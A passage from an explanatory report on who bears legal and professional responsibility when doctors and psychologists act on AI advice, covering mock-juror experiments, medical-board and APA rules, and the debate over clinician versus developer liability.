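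| Dose given | AI recommendation | US adults (1,202) | German doctors (248) | German adults (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Among American adults, the AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. German doctors rated the nonstandard dose 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended it, but its support made no significant difference to their ratings of the standard dose. Among German adults, the AI's support raised ratings of the standard dose but made no significant difference to ratings of the nonstandard dose. Every group gave its lowest rating to a doctor who rejected standard advice and used a nonstandard dose.

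These results suggest that fear of liability is more likely to push doctors towards AI advice than away from it. But the effects were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole thought even the least popular decision was defensible. The experiment varied whether the advice was standard, not whether it was right, and it covered a single cancer case. Neither team's participants debated the case as a real jury would. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case because there are still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study.

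### Professional rules for doctors

A professional body can discipline a clinician even if no patient was harmed. In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can suspend them. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards for its member boards, describes the physician as "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm that results.

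The policy expects doctors to have a rationale both for following AI advice and for departing from it. Following advice without one may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be". The board could therefore discipline the radiologist who correctly accepted the bleed warning without looking at the scan, even though no patient is owed compensation. If the tool is too complex to explain step by step, the doctor should still be able to offer a reasonable interpretation of its output.

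Under the policy, a doctor needs a stronger rationale for departing from AI advice than for following it. A doctor who departs from the advice should document why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not meet the standard of care. But medicine often offers two acceptable options, and a doctor who prefers the one the AI didn't recommend would struggle to give that reason. A doctor who follows the AI only has to explain why its option was acceptable. The policy could therefore add to the pressure to agree with the AI, though it probably wasn't meant to.

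The FSMB also recommends that hospitals and others who select AI tools train doctors to use them, give doctors performance reports and review the tools regularly. But medical boards regulate doctors, not hospitals or software companies. Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that the policy leaves responsibility with doctors even when their employer supplies the AI.

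FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will reassess that policy and recommend how boards should regulate clinical AI, especially tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. Sherman, a lawyer at the federation giving personal views, lists the group's report as due in April 2027. In May 2026 the federation approved a report on how employers and other third parties influence doctors' decisions, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. That report focuses on corporate ownership, restrictive contracts and insurers' reviews, but a hospital that sets a doctor's pace of work has a similar influence.

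### Professional rules for psychologists

Psychologists use AI to score tests, suggest interpretations and draft reports. The American Psychological Association's current ethics code predates today's language models, but it makes psychologists responsible for interpreting a test properly even if they use an automated service to score or interpret it. The association's 2025 guidance on AI applies the same principle to newer tools. It covers informed consent, bias, privacy, accuracy, human oversight and liability, and includes advice to evaluate AI output critically instead of relying on it.

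Suppose a psychologist tests a ten-year-old, and an AI system uses the scores to draft a report suggesting an attention disorder. The child slept for three hours the night before and is taking the test in a second language. The psychologist sees the child yawn and hesitate over words, but the system receives only the scores. Approving the draft would breach the psychologist's duty to take such circumstances into account, even if every score in it is correct.

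An AI-written draft may also look too good to question. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) raises the concern that AI-written notes can be long and look professional but contain little clinical insight, and that psychologists who only edit them may think less about the case. Much of the evidence for this comes from medicine and the general population, so it is uncertain how far it applies to psychologists.

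The doctors' and psychologists' rules both place final responsibility on the individual professional. The doctors' policy gives more detail on justifying agreement and disagreement with AI, and on what hospitals should provide. Neither set of rules determines whether a patient gets compensation. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft revision of the psychologists' code, states that breaking its standards does not by itself make a psychologist legally liable. The association was still discussing the revision in August 2026.

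### Should the clinician carry final responsibility?

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

The case for holding the clinician responsible is that patients need someone answerable for their care as a whole. The clinician can examine the patient, notice information the AI system didn't have and reject its advice. If doctors could blame the software for every missed bleed, some would check less carefully. A clear rule also stops the hospital and the developer from blaming each other while the patient waits.

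The opposing argument, as with marking, is that the developer and the hospital often have more control than the radiologist over the causes of an error. Holding the radiologist responsible gives neither of them much reason to change, and it may turn the radiologist into a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

The case for blaming clinicians depends largely on whether blame makes them better at catching errors. The experiments on AI advice give little reason to expect a large effect, because reviewers missed many errors they were trying to find. The mock-juror results suggest that blame may instead make clinicians agree with the AI more often. That would help when the AI is right, but clinicians would miss more of its errors.

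If developers bore all the liability, they might withdraw useful tools, raise prices or add so many warnings that responsibility shifts back to the doctor. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* cites a similar concern that strict liability rules could hold back new technology.

It is better to separate compensation from discipline. The hospital and the developer could pay for harm caused by their own choices, such as an impossible workload or an undisclosed weakness, and a professional board could still discipline a radiologist who signed reports without opening the scans. Patients in England already have something close to this when they sue an NHS trust, but the trust's payment doesn't show whether the radiologist, the workload or the software caused the error. Hospitals would need to investigate that separately, and even then a developer's contract might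 make them pay.

Discipline works only if there is a clinician to discipline. In January 2026 Utah's AI office, not its medical board, authorised the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions using AI, with doctors reviewing the renewals in the first phase. Sherman reports that the board asked the state to suspend the scheme, but the state declined. If the company later renews prescriptions without a doctor's review, the board may have nobody to discipline for a dangerous renewal, unless state law gives it power over the tool or the company.
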